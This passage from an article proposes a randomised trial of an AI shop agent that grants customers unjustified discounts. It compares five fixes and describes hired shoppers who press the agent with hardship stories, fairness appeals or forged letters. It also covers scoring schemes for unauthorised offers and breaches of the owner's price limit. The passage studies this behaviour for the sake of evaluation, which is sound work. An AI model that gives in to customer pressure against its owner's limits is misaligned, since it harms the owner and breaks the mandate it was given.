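|---|---|---|
| Training to please | General model | Same model after training to bargain honestly for an owner |
| Missing costs | Agent sees selling prices only | Agent also sees what each item cost |
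| Lost memory | Owner's rules appear once, at the start | Software repeats the rules before every reply |
| Absent procedures | Agent grants concessions freely | Agent must complete a checklist before each concession |
| Unclear mandate | Prompt calls the agent the owner | Prompt names the owner and limits discounts to 10% without approval |

The five changes can be combined in 32 ways, but the trial doesn't need a large sample for each combination. Suppose customers obtain an unjustified concession in 20% of conversations and an effective change would halve that rate. The trial would need about 200 conversations with the change and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 400 conversations could test all five changes, because each conversation provides evidence on every change. Testing whether two changes work better together would require more conversations.

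Customers complicate this calculation by sharing discount codes with colleagues. One concession can then lead to several more, including in conversations with a different version of the agent. Assigning one version to a whole shop for several weeks would reduce the problem but require a longer trial. Andon Labs had enough customers to attempt one by August 2025, with more than 500 users across seven machines.

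The trial should also control the pressure that customers apply. Hired shoppers could visit every version equally often, some with a plain request and others with a hardship story, an appeal to fairness or a forged letter. Ordinary customers would shop as usual, so the organisers could check whether the hired shoppers were typical.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised study of a sales agent on real websites, offers a scoring method that other trials could follow. It labels each of the agent's messages for unauthorised offers, unsupported claims and banned sales tactics, and treats honesty, customers' welfare and revenue as equally important. For negotiations, *TERMS-Bench* (2026) counts breaking the owner's price limit as a critical fault and records formatting errors separately, which helps to distinguish disloyalty from clumsiness. People who don't know which version of the agent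 wrote the messages should label them, preferably at an organisation that sells neither the model nor the shop.

Staff would still have to stop illegal or ruinous deals. The organisers could record what the agent had agreed to before staff stepped in, and report the loss those deals would have caused alongside the actual loss.

Finally, a person should run some of the same shops for a few weeks with the same prices, tools, chat channel and hired shoppers. If that person also lost money, the shop itself would be a likely cause. If they made a profit while giving away far less, the owner would have good reason to blame the agent.
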